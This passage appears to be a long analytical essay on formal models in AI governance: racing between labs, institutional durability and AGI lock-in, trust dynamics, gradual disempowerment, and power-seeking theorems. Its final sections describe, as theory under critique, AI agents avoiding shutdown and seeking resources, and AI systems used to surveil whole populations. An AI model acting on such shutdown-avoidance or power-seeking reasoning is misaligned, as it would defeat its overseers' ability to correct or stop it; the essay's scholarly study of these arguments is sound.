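Fudenberg and Koh (2026) present a richer model of repeated choice in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which appeared shortly after Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called in September 2026 for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. In the model, two firms can change speed at any moment, from a full pause to a full sprint, while safety research advances at its own steady pace. Once the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both firms' profits. The firms race if the risk is low and pace themselves if it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can be an equilibrium.

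Their formulas make it possible to work out roughly what "low" means. Let r be the rate at which firms discount future profits, k the rate at which both firms' profits grow when both sprint, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of a sprint. If the risk of disaster is a constant λ per year while they race, the two options are worth, relative to current profit:

racing together: 1/(r − k + λ)
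pacing together: 1/(r − gk)

Pacing is worth at least as much to the firms as racing only if λ ≥ (1 − g)k, where λ is the yearly risk of catastrophe from racing. If profits grow by 20% a year in a sprint (k = 0.2) and safety research moves at half speed (g = 0.5), restraint lowers profit growth by 10 percentage points, so it pays only if the yearly risk is about 10% or more. At 5%, both firms would earn more by racing together, so they face no dilemma over profits. The public still has a problem, because a 5% yearly risk of catastrophe is enormous. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits, and note that firms that cared about the harm to society would find it easier to hold back.

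This model also reverses the result about information. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing becomes harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. In the one-off race, a team can use what it learns about a rival only to decide how much risk to take. In the continuing race, it can also respond to a rival's sprint by sprinting itself, and the prospect of that response deters the rival. The continuing race therefore gives a government reason to want labs to disclose their capabilities, while the one-off race gives it reason for caution. The continuing race seems closer to the AI industry on this point, since companies have been watching and responding to each other's releases for years.

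The result about the number of competitors has held up better. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues showed this year that splitting an industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two firms, so it can't confirm or contradict this.

Enmity also remains important, though under other names. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that can each race towards superintelligence or observe a moratorium. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. The analysis sets the safety level at 0.85 for a racing country and 1 for a country observing the moratorium. If these numbers are the chances that things end safely, a country that races and is certain to win has an expected payoff of 0.85. With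 W = 0.1, losing to a perfectly safe rival is worth 0.9, so a country does worse by racing a rival that has stopped. With W = 0.9, a safe loss is worth only 0.1, and racing looks much better.

The risk of disaster depends heavily on how bad it is to lose, so promises to share the prize can help. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model of Armstrong and colleagues to study a promise by developers to give away part of any enormous profits. In a simpler case, the winner has to give a third of the prize to the loser. A safe loss is then worth half as much as a safe win, which is the same as lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5. For two teams that know nothing about their capabilities, this reduces the chance of disaster from 50% to zero. But the teams have to believe the promise, and it may be hard to enforce against the owner of the most powerful technology in the world.

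Another assumption, made in *To regulate or not* (2019), is that a disaster hurts only the developer who caused it. Unsafe developers in this model move faster and save the cost of precautions. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses a similar game, in which teams share the market in proportion to their speed. An unsafe team that moves one and a half times as fast as a safe rival gets 60% of the market instead of half. If nothing else mattered, a 1 in 6 chance of losing everything would cancel this gain, since 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5. A regulator who caught unsafe teams one time in six and confiscated their earnings would have the same effect. When a disaster also ruins the safe team, causing one no longer puts the unsafe team behind its rival, which removes some of the deterrent.

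In several models, whoever is behind takes more risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this is true of weak teams that know they are weak, and in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the follower always sprints while the leader may pause. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put pairs of participants in a race where they chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when it would end. Their own early choices, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind all contributed to unsafe choices, so a taste for risk wasn't the whole explanation. But this was an invented game, and a board of directors with lawyers and insurers may respond differently.

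### What an uncalibrated model establishes

Nobody has measured the enmity between two AI labs on a scale from 0 to 1, so the 50% in the worked example is not an estimate, and it would be a mistake to quote it in a policy debate. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* goes further and computes how much the firms' impatience, the harm they impose on each other and the contest for the prize each contribute to racing over a calibrated period of AI takeoff. Calibrating a model means setting its numbers from data, but nobody has yet observed a takeoff, so any calibration of one has to rely partly on assumptions.

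An uncalibrated model can still be a possibility result, a demonstration that an outcome can arise from stated assumptions. Armstrong and colleagues refute the claim that more information always makes a race safer, even if no real lab resembles the teams in their model. Arguing from the model that real labs will behave dangerously requires a reason to think it applies to them.

*Credible Worlds* (Sugden, 2000) offers such a reason. One example it uses is Thomas Schelling's model of racial segregation, which anyone can run with coins on a chequered board. Pennies and dimes stand for people from two groups. A person is content if, say, at least a third of their neighbours are from their own group, and otherwise moves to the nearest square where they would be content. The board ends up sharply divided, even though nobody insists on being in the majority. Sugden ran the model on a computer and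 got the same result.

Strictly speaking, this proves something only about boards and coins. Sugden argues that we draw conclusions about real cities from it by induction, much as someone who has seen segregation in Baltimore and Philadelphia expects to find it in Cleveland. On his view, the imaginary city is one more city to learn from, and we should trust it more the more easily we can believe it could exist. Its details can be invented, as a novelist invents a character's name and age, but its assumptions have to be consistent with each other and with what we know about how people behave.

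By this standard, some assumptions in *Racing to the precipice* are harmless. A modeler has to choose some distribution of capabilities, and the paper makes them equally likely to fall anywhere in a range. The assumption that teams choose their safety level once and never respond to each other is more serious, because the paper's result about information reverses without it. Race models are also harder to draw conclusions from than Schelling's model of segregation. He needed only a cause for the segregation already visible in American cities, while someone who predicts a disastrous AI race has to infer from the model an outcome that nobody has yet seen.

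Sugden admits that he cannot fully say what makes a model credible. This is a weakness, since people who already consider AI companies reckless will find a model full of reckless companies easy to believe. Sugden (2009), in *Credible worlds, capacities and mechanisms*, compares his view with two others. One is that models might isolate the "capacities" of causes, meaning what a cause tends to do even when other causes hide its effect. The other is that they might only explore concepts that later theories will use. The idea of capacities suits race models quite well. Competition could push every lab towards haste while liability law and the fear of scandal push harder the other way, so that safety improves.

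### Did the prisoner's dilemma explain the trench truces?

If simple games capture real causes, they should have explained some real events by now. In the most famous attempt, from 1984, the political scientist Robert Axelrod used the repeated prisoner's dilemma to explain the unofficial truces of the First World War. Soldiers on the Western Front often stopped trying to kill each other, at mealtimes or for much longer, despite constant pressure from their commanders. Axelrod argued that both sides were playing tit for tat, a strategy in which a player starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

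Much of the history fits. Soldiers answered breaches with limited retaliation. They showed what they could do by firing at a barn, which kept the threat credible without hurting anyone. Experienced soldiers taught newcomers the local rules, so truces outlasted the units that started them. The truces collapsed when headquarters began to order frequent raids, which soldiers could not fake because a raid had to produce prisoners or casualties.

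Northcott and Alexandrova (2015), in *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*, checked this account against the work of John Ashworth, the historian on whom Axelrod relied. They found that it left out or got wrong much of what mattered:

- Retaliation was typically three times as strong as the breach, not equal to it.
- If both sides play tit for tat, nobody ever breaks the truce, but breaches were common, and the soldiers needed ways to calm things down afterwards.
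- Truces lasted partly because soldiers came to see them as a moral duty and turned them into rituals. Axelrod conceded that his theory didn't cover this.
- By Ashworth's estimate, truces existed only about a quarter of the time. The game offers no explanation for the other three quarters. Ashworth does, because truces arose overwhelmingly between non-elite units, which had different attitudes and incentives from elite ones.

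The statistician Andrew Gelman argues on the political science site Good Authority that the soldiers generally weren't in a prisoner's dilemma. A soldier who shoots exposes himself to danger, so he is safer holding his fire, even if he will never meet the same enemy again. One reader of Gelman's post *Joanne Gowa scooped me by 22 years* (2010) defended Axelrod, saying that in a single encounter a soldier would gain by shooting the enemy and going home to fame and money. Gelman replied that the soldier would still have no personal incentive to risk his life. They disagree about whose payoffs belong in the table, and anyone modeling a race also has to decide this. A company might gain a great deal by hurrying, while an engineer who owns no shares in it gains nothing and may be worse off.

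Northcott and Alexandrova consider several defences of the prisoner's dilemma. One is that researchers have studied it in thousands of laboratory experiments. They answer that most of these experiments explore what one has to add to the game to predict behaviour, such as friendship between the players, and that results from the laboratory often don't carry over outside it. Another defence is that the game shows what people ought to do, even if they don't do it, but this advice is good only if they are in that game.

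A more modest defence is that the game points researchers to the right questions. Northcott and Alexandrova grant that it has done this elsewhere, for instance in work on how entrepreneurs deal with their investors. They say it added nothing to our understanding of the trench truces, because the soldiers already understood reciprocity. One soldier wrote a story in which the British call off a raid and the Germans give them a corpse to show to headquarters. The game also drew attention away from the rituals and from the places where no truce arose.

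Northcott and Alexandrova's case is convincing for the truces, though they admit that a single example doesn't prove much about the whole literature. Axelrod's best evidence is still the raids, because when conditions changed, behaviour changed as his theory predicts. But many soldiers had also predicted this without any game theory. Northcott and Alexandrova recommend detailed historical research instead. Ashworth could do this for the trenches by reading letters and interviewing veterans, but the full history of an AI race can't be studied before the race finishes. A model may therefore be the best available starting point, even for someone who accepts everything they say about Axelrod.

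### When models agree

Researchers can test a model without waiting for events by changing its assumptions and seeing which results survive. This is called robustness analysis. The biologist Richard Levins championed it in 1966, writing that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." He reasoned that every model in his field contained falsehoods, but that if several models with different falsehoods lead to the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any of those falsehoods.

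*Robustness Analysis* (Weisberg 2005) uses predators and prey as an example. In the simplest model, the average number of prey is m/(ab) and the average number of predators is r/a, where r is the growth rate of the prey, m the death rate of the predators, a the rate of capture, and b the rate at which predators turn captured prey into offspring. If r = 1, m = 0.5, a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the averages are 25 prey and 10 predators. In this model, a pesticide that harms both species can increase the number of prey. If it lowers r to 0.8 and raises m to 0.7, the averages become 35 prey and 8 predators.

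The model also has unrealistic features, such as populations that swing up and down forever. If we add a limit of 100 on the number of prey that the land can feed, the endless swings disappear, but the pesticide still raises the prey from 25 to 35 and lowers the predators from 7.5 to 5.2. The prey also still gain relative to the predators under further changes, such as a limit on how much each predator can eat.

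Weisberg describes four steps. The researcher looks for a result that a varied group of models share, then for the common structure that produces it. The researcher then interprets the mathematics as a claim about real things, and finally looks for conditions under which the structure would not produce the result. These steps lead to a conditional claim that, other things being equal, if a system has this structure, it will show this result.

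*A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building* (Orzack and Sober, 1993) objected that agreement among models is not evidence. If we know that at least one of the models is true, whatever they all imply is true. But if all of them are false, or we can't tell whether any is true, their agreement gives us no reason to believe the result, since it may come from a false assumption they share.

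Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, answered that he had never meant robustness to replace observation. Researchers need observation to choose the structure that the models share, and later to test the predictions. Weisberg accepts the objection for arbitrary collections of models, but points out that a robust result is a conditional statement. To apply it, researchers must still find out whether the real system has the common structure and whether anything else overrides it. That seems right, because agreement among models can show that a result doesn't depend on their incidental assumptions, but it can't test the assumption they all share.

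Race models differ enough in how they treat safety that comparing them can show which results are robust. Armstrong and colleagues treat safety as a one-off choice, while Fudenberg and Koh treat it as a benchmark that advances by itself. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), safety is something developers learn by waiting, at a rate they can't influence. The conclusion that information is dangerous does not hold across these models. A better candidate for a robust result is that developers take more risk when coming second is much worse than coming first, provided that caution makes them lose their lead.

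Orzack and Sober's objection applies to that last condition, because all of these models assume in some form that a developer who slows down or takes more care gives something up to its rival. If customers instead trusted careful labs with their most valuable work, and the labs learned faster from it, the winner in *Racing to the precipice* would be the team with the highest c + s instead of c − s. Every team would then choose total safety, and the chance of disaster would be zero for any number of teams and any degree of enmity. We can't find out which sign is right by building more models with the minus sign, but we might from records of what labs gained or lost when they delayed a product for safety reasons.

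## Can an argument show that an AI governance arrangement will last or collapse?

An argument can show how long an AI governance arrangement would last if we assume a certain risk, feedback or balance of power. It can rarely show that the assumption is true, which weakens predictions of both collapse and permanence.

An arrangement is stable if it tends to return to its earlier state after a disturbance, durable if it lasts a long time, and legitimate if the people under it have good reason to accept its authority. A licensing board that recovers from every scandal within a month is stable, but it won't be durable if its founding law expires next year. A treaty that lasts for decades because nobody has a reason to break it, then falls apart at the first violation, is durable but not stable. A secret police force can be stable and durable without being legitimate.

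Researchers also use "stable" in different senses. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) calls an institution very stable if it will very probably persist for a very long time. *Stability of AI Governance Systems* (Lai, Liang and Huang, 2026) uses the word to mean recovery after a shock. A proof that an arrangement recovers after a shock doesn't support a claim that it will last.

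### Does every arrangement fail eventually?

Suppose an agency that inspects data centres has a 1% chance of collapsing each year. Its chance of surviving 100 years is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and its chance of surviving 1,000 years is about 0.004%. The chance approaches zero over time, which is why people say that any arrangement with some yearly risk eventually fails.

But "some yearly risk" isn't enough to get that conclusion. Suppose the risk is 1/4 in the first year, 1/9 in the second, 1/16 in the third and so on. There is some risk every year, and the chance of surviving all of them is

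(1·3)/(2·2) × (2·4)/(3·3) × (3·5)/(4·4) × …

When we multiply the yearly survival chances together, most of the terms cancel, and the chance of surviving N years is (N + 2)/(2(N + 1)). That is 75% after one year, 55% after ten and 50.5% after a hundred. It keeps falling towards 50% but never goes below it, so this agency has an even chance of lasting forever.

A falling risk doesn't guarantee this either. With yearly risks of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of surviving N years is 1/(N + 1), which is 1% after 99 years and approaches zero. When every yearly risk is below 1, an arrangement has some chance of lasting for ever if and only if the risks add up to a finite number, as they do in the first series but not in the second.

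The argument that "everything fails eventually" relies on an unstated empirical assumption about the hazard rate, the probability that an arrangement fails in a given period if it has survived until then. It assumes that this rate stays above some fixed floor, or at least falls very slowly. An agency's hazard rate might fall as its staff gain experience and companies build their plans around its rules. It might rise if training a dangerous AI system becomes so cheap that people can do it where inspectors don't look.

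Not knowing the rate also changes the answer. Suppose half of all agencies have a 2% yearly risk of failure and the other half can't fail. The average risk in the first year is 1%, as before, but now 57% of agencies survive for 100 years instead of 37%. The survivors' average yearly risk is only 0.23%, because most of the fragile agencies have failed, even though no agency has become safer. So a historian who finds that old institutions rarely collapse can't conclude from this that institutions become safer as they age.

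People who study the survival of humanity disagree about the same premise. The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote of a "time of perils", a dangerous period that a civilisation might pass through safely. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put the risk of existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, but thought that humanity could bring the risk down and keep it low. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that we have good reason to expect such a fall.

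Thorstad shows that the value of reducing extinction risk today depends heavily on whether the risk later falls. If the risk is 20% in every century, humanity will survive four more centuries on average, and removing all the risk from the present century raises this to five. If the risk is 1%, the same action raises the average from 99 centuries to 100, which is also a gain of one century. Someone who thinks that today's precautions protect millions of future centuries therefore has to believe that the risk will later fall to almost nothing. Thorstad finds the usual reasons for believing this, such as the settlement of other planets, too weak.

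Finnveden and colleagues suggest how an institution's hazard rate could fall over time. The institution might at first invest only enough to expect a few decades of survival, then use those decades to prepare for a few centuries, and so on. If the first stage has a 10% risk of failure and each later stage has half the risk of the one before, the institution has about an 81% chance of never failing. Nobody knows whether real institutions can keep halving their risk, but it is mathematically possible.

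The argument also works in reverse. If society has some fixed probability each year of entering a stable state, it will eventually end up in one. The state doesn't have to be perfectly stable for this to matter. If society has a 1% chance each year of entering such a state and a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of leaving it, it will spend 99.9% of its time in such states over the long run. "Everything locks in eventually" and "everything fails eventually" therefore have the same form, and both assume a rate that doesn't shrink toward zero. Anyone who relies on one of them has to explain why the rate in the other would be lower.

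"Eventually" is also too vague for most policy questions. The agency with a constant 1% annual risk has an 82% chance of surviving for twenty years, which may be as long as a government needs it.

### Could AGI make an institution last for millions of years?

Finnveden and colleagues argue that a hazard rate close to zero is technically achievable. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. Their argument has three steps.

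The first is about preserving information. The founders of an institution could store many copies of its goals in great detail, even as whole digital minds that judge new cases. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted before the next check, when the institution restores all copies to the majority version. With three copies, the majority is wrong about once in 3,400 checks, and with five, about once in 100,000. The chance of an error shrinks exponentially as the number of copies grows, as long as the errors are independent. A meteor that hit a computer would corrupt every copy stored there, so the institution would also spread its copies around the world.

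The second step is to carry out the institution's goals. Perfectly stored goals are useless if the staff stop following them, as human staff often do, so AGI systems could do all the work instead. These systems have to keep learning, which might change their values, so Finnveden and colleagues describe several safeguards. The institution could regularly reset its systems to a tested state. For an important decision, it could start many fresh copies of the original system, brief each one differently and compare their judgments. If some argument kept corrupting the systems, the institution could keep them away from that argument and, in the extreme case, stop all progress in philosophy.

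The third step is about preventing disruption. Past regimes fell to foreign armies, the deaths of their leaders, new technologies that favoured other values, and rebellions. Nazi Germany, for example, was meant to last a thousand years but fell after twelve because it lost a war. A world government would have no foreign enemies, AGI systems don't age, and loyal ones wouldn't join a coup. Finnveden and colleagues calculate that renting computing power comparable to a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022, and they expect the price to fall. An institution with most of the world's wealth could therefore afford to have an AI system watch every person on the planet.

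"AGI and Lock-in" claims that an extremely stable institution would be feasible, but says little about whether anyone will build one. It explicitly doesn't argue that the long-run future depends heavily on what we do now, since almost nobody may want an institution that its own founders can't change, or most people may agree on what is good after thinking for long enough. It also doesn't argue that extreme stability would take great effort, because it might come about by default once people stop dying of old age and no major inventions remain. Nor does it treat lock-in as always bad. Some stability might protect human rights or democracy, and an institution could be immune to every source of change except voting.

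For an even chance of lasting a million years, an arrangement's hazard rate, meaning its yearly risk of collapse, can average no more than about 1 in 1.4 million. For a trillion years, it has to be a million times smaller. Ord estimated the risk to humanity from natural disasters at about 1 in 10,000 per century. If that rate stayed constant, humanity would have only a 37% chance of surviving for a million years. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an AI civilisation would be much harder to destroy. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten people everywhere mainly by filling the air with dust that kills crops, which machines with nuclear power would not need.

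This is a good answer for asteroids, but the safeguards against changing values are weaker, because voting among copies helps only if their errors are independent. Suppose there is a 1% chance that all the systems share a flaw from their original training, such as a subtle misreading of the word "consent". A thousand copies would then make the same mistake as one, so voting leaves the chance of a wrong verdict from this flaw at 1%. Briefing the copies differently may expose some shared flaws, but not one that appears under every briefing. Finnveden and colleagues consider this second step less certain than the other two and admit that they can't identify and exclude every source of drift.

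The third step also assumes an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance. In the paper's main claim, the institution gains that dominance because a large majority of the world's powers agree to set it up. The argument for durability therefore starts after the hardest political problem, securing that agreement, has been solved. The paper also concedes that an institution this centralised might be vulnerable to a hack that a more divided world would survive.

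An institution's own goals can also keep it from lasting. In a footnote, Finnveden and colleagues describe an institution that aims to keep power, obey the people, and avoid influencing their beliefs. If a new technology makes people want a different government, the institution has to give up one of these goals. Tyrannies don't face this problem in the way democratic institutions do, so the argument for lock-in may be stronger for the kinds that most people fear.

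The argument that an institution could last millions of years on Earth is fairly strong, because an institution willing to halt all progress would remove most of the reasons for change. The argument is much weaker for trillions of years, because nobody has experience with risks of one in a trillion. Finnveden and colleagues still think a society that lasts that long is more likely than not to be possible, apart from the danger of meeting aliens.

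### When does a controversy grow instead of fading?

Lai and colleagues study a much shorter period with much more mathematics. They model how public trust in a government's AI systems and controversies about those systems affect each other, and derive an exact condition for recovery. Trust at time t is a list T(t) with one number between 0 and 2 for each person, and S(t) lists how intense the controversy seems to each of them. The equations are

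T(t+1) = AWT(t) + (I − A)T₁ + BS(t)
S(t+1) = μ + Σ γ^(t−i) [αT(i) + βS(i)], summed from i = 0 to t

In the first equation, W represents who listens to whom, A is how easily people are influenced, and T₁ is the level of trust each person tends to return to. B is how strongly people react to controversy, and its entries are negative in the simulations because controversy erodes trust. In the second equation, μ is the normal level of controversy, α is the effect of trust on controversy, β is how much controversy leads to more controversy, and γ is how slowly people forget.

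Lai and colleagues simplify this by storing the whole sum in one memory variable, H. Each step then multiplies any deviation of trust and memory from equilibrium by a fixed matrix with rows (AW, B) and (αI, (β + γ)I). Every deviation dies out if and only if the matrix's spectral radius, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is below 1. An eigenvalue is a factor by which the matrix stretches or shrinks deviations of a particular kind.

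For a single person the matrix has only four numbers, with rows (a, b) and (α, β + γ), and its eigenvalues solve

λ² − (a + β + γ)λ + a(β + γ) − αb = 0

Take a = 0.65, b = −0.03, α = 0.005 and γ = 0.5, which fit the values and ranges in the paper's basic simulation, and vary only β:

| | β | Eigenvalues | A deviation of 1 after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.4 | 0.899 and 0.651 | about 0.35 |
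| Unstable | 0.6 | 1.100 and 0.650 | about 2.6 |

In the stable case, the effect of a scandal shrinks by about a tenth at each step. In the unstable case, it grows by a tenth at each step and doubles in a little over seven steps. A unit of controversy adds β units at the next step, βγ at the one after that, and so on, so it directly triggers β/(1 − γ) units of new controversy in total. Controversy grows if this total is greater than 1. The total is 0.8 in the stable case and 1.2 in the unstable case.

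The level of trust doesn't appear in the matrix. In the stable case, with controversy at its normal level of 0.1, a person whose trust tends towards 1.8 settles at about 1.75, and one whose trust tends towards 0.3 settles at about 0.26. Both recover from a scandal at the same speed. Lai and colleagues conclude that a trusted system can be fragile and a distrusted one stable, contrary to the common assumption that trust protects a system from collapse. The conclusion holds within the model, but it follows from the assumption that β, γ and the reactions to scandal are the same at every level of trust.

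The sign of α matters even more. Lai and colleagues make α zero or positive, so trust either has no effect on controversy or increases it. They reason that trust goes with attention, and that people who expect near-perfect performance react strongly when a system fails. When α is positive, the loss of trust after one scandal dampens the next. Many people would expect the opposite, that a distrustful public is quicker to treat a mistake as a scandal.

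The sign of α can decide the outcome when trust matters more. With b = −0.2, and a = 0.65 and β + γ = 0.9 unchanged, the system recovers if α = 0.2 (spectral radius about 0.79) but diverges if α = −0.2 (about 1.01), even though controversy on its own would still fade. Lai and colleagues call the positive sign a modeling choice and acknowledge that changing it alone changes the result. Until somebody measures the sign, we can't use the model to tell whether distrust helps or hurts recovery.

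The paper also states other limits. The equations are linear, so they leave out tipping points and the natural limits on how far trust can fall. They contain no random shocks, and nobody has yet fitted the numbers to surveys or other data. In this model, a single scandal, however large, can't make a stable system unstable, because it doesn't change the matrix. In the unstable case, the values soon leave the range from 0 to 2 in which they mean anything, so that case shouldn't be read as a forecast that trust will fall for ever.

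A recovery in trust doesn't show that an arrangement is legitimate either. Lai and colleagues point out that trust may return because an agency repaired the harm or because its victims gave up complaining. Their equations don't include fairness, and they want it assessed separately from recovery. A government would be misusing the model if it used it to argue that its welfare software was sound because protests had died down.

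### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply the idea of feedback to society as a whole. They argue that people could lose control of their future without any AI system seizing power. Governments, markets and cultures serve people reasonably well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy but mainly, they argue, because these systems can't work without people.

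About 60% of American GDP goes to labour, and about 70% is consumer spending, so companies need people both to make things and to buy them. States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight, and soldiers can refuse an order to shoot. Even harmful ideologies have needed living followers, which limited the damage they could do. If AI takes over all these roles, companies, states and ideologies may carry on without having to keep anyone healthy, educated or content.

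Finnveden and colleagues also describe institutions that no longer need people, but conclude that such institutions could keep their goals almost for ever. The two arguments make different assumptions about power. *AGI and Lock-in* describes one dominant institution whose AI systems are loyal to a fixed set of goals. Kulveit and colleagues describe many competing companies and states, each replacing people because its rivals do. Institutions that no longer need people could therefore keep their goals or drift, depending on whether anyone can end the competition.

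One objection is that the economy, culture and the state keep each other in check. If machines take people's jobs, voters can tax the machines' owners and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues answer that people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them for taxes, and they'd have less power to resist if it cut the payments. Companies that had grown rich by replacing workers could also spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising that made further replacement easier.

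Their best historical evidence that governments serve the people they need comes from rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue and tend to answer less to their citizens. But being needed isn't sufficient for good treatment. Slave owners depended completely on slaves' labour and treated them terribly. Slaves couldn't safely withhold their work, so bargaining power seems to matter more than usefulness. Being needed isn't necessary either, since democracies spend heavily on pensions for people who have stopped working.

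Norway is a harder case for Kulveit and colleagues, because it was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Today's democracies would also acquire their AI revenue after building their institutions. Norway suggests that the order of events matters, but it doesn't refute the argument, because the state still taxes its citizens and needs their work. The evidence indicates that states tend to care less about people they don't need, though other forces can outweigh this tendency.

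Whether this feedback leads to a runaway loss of control depends on its strength. Suppose people lose 10 points of economic influence, and every loss in the economy or in politics causes a further loss half as large in the other. The losses of 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on level off at a total of 20 points, about 13.3 in the economy and 6.7 in politics. If each loss instead caused another that was 10% larger, people would soon have no influence left. The systems reinforce each other in both cases. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to expect reinforcement, but they don't estimate how strong it is.

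One of Kulveit and colleagues' own examples shows why the strength matters. As they say, the tobacco industry used its money for decades to influence both laws and public attitudes. Yet many governments eventually taxed cigarettes heavily and banned the advertising, and smoking declined, though far too late for millions of smokers. They would probably reply that the people who pushed for these changes still had votes, jobs and money, which is a fair point about timing.

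In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes this criticism more generally, objecting that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes things worse and depict a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. People interpret what is happening to them and organise against it. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over the use of AI. Jedlička expects conflict between groups that earn their living from AI and groups that lose from it, and thinks this conflict could redirect the process.

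Jedlička is right that a smooth decline is unlikely, but his examples don't all point to a better outcome. The machine breakers lost, and he accepts that the direct effects of their revolts were often short-lived. The writers did better, but the studios still needed them. If workers can strike effectively only while they are needed, resistance will work best early and may fail once AI can do the work, which is what Kulveit and colleagues fear. They also think AI surveillance could stop a revolt before it started. That is plausible for a rich police state, but harder to assume for every country.

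Jedlička also objects to the claim by Kulveit and colleagues that the disempowerment would be "global and permanent". Europe, China and the United States regulate AI quite differently, and he expects their paths to diverge. But *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a country which gives up the benefits of AI to protect its people may fall behind the countries that don't. The claim that disempowerment would be global therefore depends on the same assumption as the race models, that a competitor loses its position by being cautious. The claim that it would be permanent also requires a hazard rate close to zero, which Kulveit and colleagues don't argue for in nearly as much detail as *AGI and Lock-in* does.

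Kulveit and colleagues suggest checking whether the process has begun by tracking measures such as labour's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. When they wrote, labour's share had stayed near 60% for over a century. A steady share is only weak evidence against their argument, though, because they expect the change to come later. In their simplified model, wages even rise for a while before they collapse, so a decade of rising wages would fit the argument as well as a decade of falling wages.

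## When does "most possible systems would" support "this is likely"?

A counting argument infers that the actual case probably has a property because most possible cases have it. This inference is justified only if we know something about how the actual case is selected from the possible ones, which counting arguments often leave out. The most prominent example in AI safety concludes that advanced AI systems will seek power, because power would help with most of the goals they could have. Researchers have turned this argument into theorems and philosophers have criticized the theorems, so we can see quite precisely where it depends on empirical evidence.

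### Where the two thirds comes from

Suppose an AI system can either shut down or keep running, and if it keeps running, it can make either maps or music. It takes whichever action leads to the end state with the highest reward, but we don't know the rewards. If we treat the three rewards as independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so staying on is the best action in two thirds of cases.

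Other assumptions about the rewards give other answers:

| Assumption about the rewards | Chance that staying on is best |
|---|---|
| Three independent draws from the same distribution | 66.7% |
| Shutdown's reward has a wider range | 33.3% |
| Maps and music always have the same reward | 50% |
| Jazz and opera count as separate end states | 75% |

In the second row, shutdown's reward is uniform between 0 and 2 and the other two are uniform between 0 and 1, as if developers had tried with mixed success to make the system accept shutdown. Half the time, shutdown's reward is above 1 and is therefore the highest. The rest of the time, it is the highest in one draw out of three, so overall it is the highest two thirds of the time. In the last row, we keep the same system but split music into jazz and opera and assume that their rewards are independent.

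A probability measure is a rule that assigns a probability to every set of possibilities and assigns 1 to the set of all of them. We can't replace it by counting goals, because there are infinitely many. Gallow proves in *Instrumental Divergence* that if two actions have different expected consequences, infinitely many sets of desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second. To say that "more" goals favour one action, we need a way to compare the two infinite collections.

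### The power-seeking theorem

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote *Racing to the precipice* with two others, gave the argument about power its standard form in 2012. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some things would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His list includes survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Later writers grouped most of these under "power". For example, a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi can't do so once it is off, and could calculate more of them with more computers. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any final goal.

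Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, set out to prove a version of the thesis, and published the final theorem in 2021. They used Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. They defined the power of a state s as

(1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V(s) − R(s)]

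where R(s) is the reward for s itself, V(s) is the most the agent can collect from s onwards, and the average runs over the reward functions the agent might have. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a shut-down agent has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

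The theorem takes any assignment of rewards and considers every way of swapping them between states, so it doesn't rely on that uniform distribution. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with the video game Pac-Man. If dying to a ghost is worth 10, reaching a cherry 5 and reaching an apple 0, the player does best by dying. But there are six ways to distribute those three numbers among the outcomes, and staying alive is best in four of them.

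In general, suppose the options that follow action A include a copy of those that follow action B, meaning that relabelling some states turns B's options into part of A's. If the agent can reach the states in question only through these two actions, then at any discount rate, at least as many permutations of the rewards favour A as favour B. Models often represent shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave, and in many such models most permutations favour avoiding it.

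The proof covers agents that choose optimally in environments with finitely many states, all of which they can observe. "Most permutations" implies "probably" if all permutations are equally likely, but the theorem does not show that they are. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of power depends on the distribution of rewards, and that if shutdown is the only state with a reward, it is also the most powerful state. Their most alarming claim, that far-sighted agents tend to gather resources at the expense of everyone else, is a conjecture and not part of the theorem.

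### Turner's qualifications

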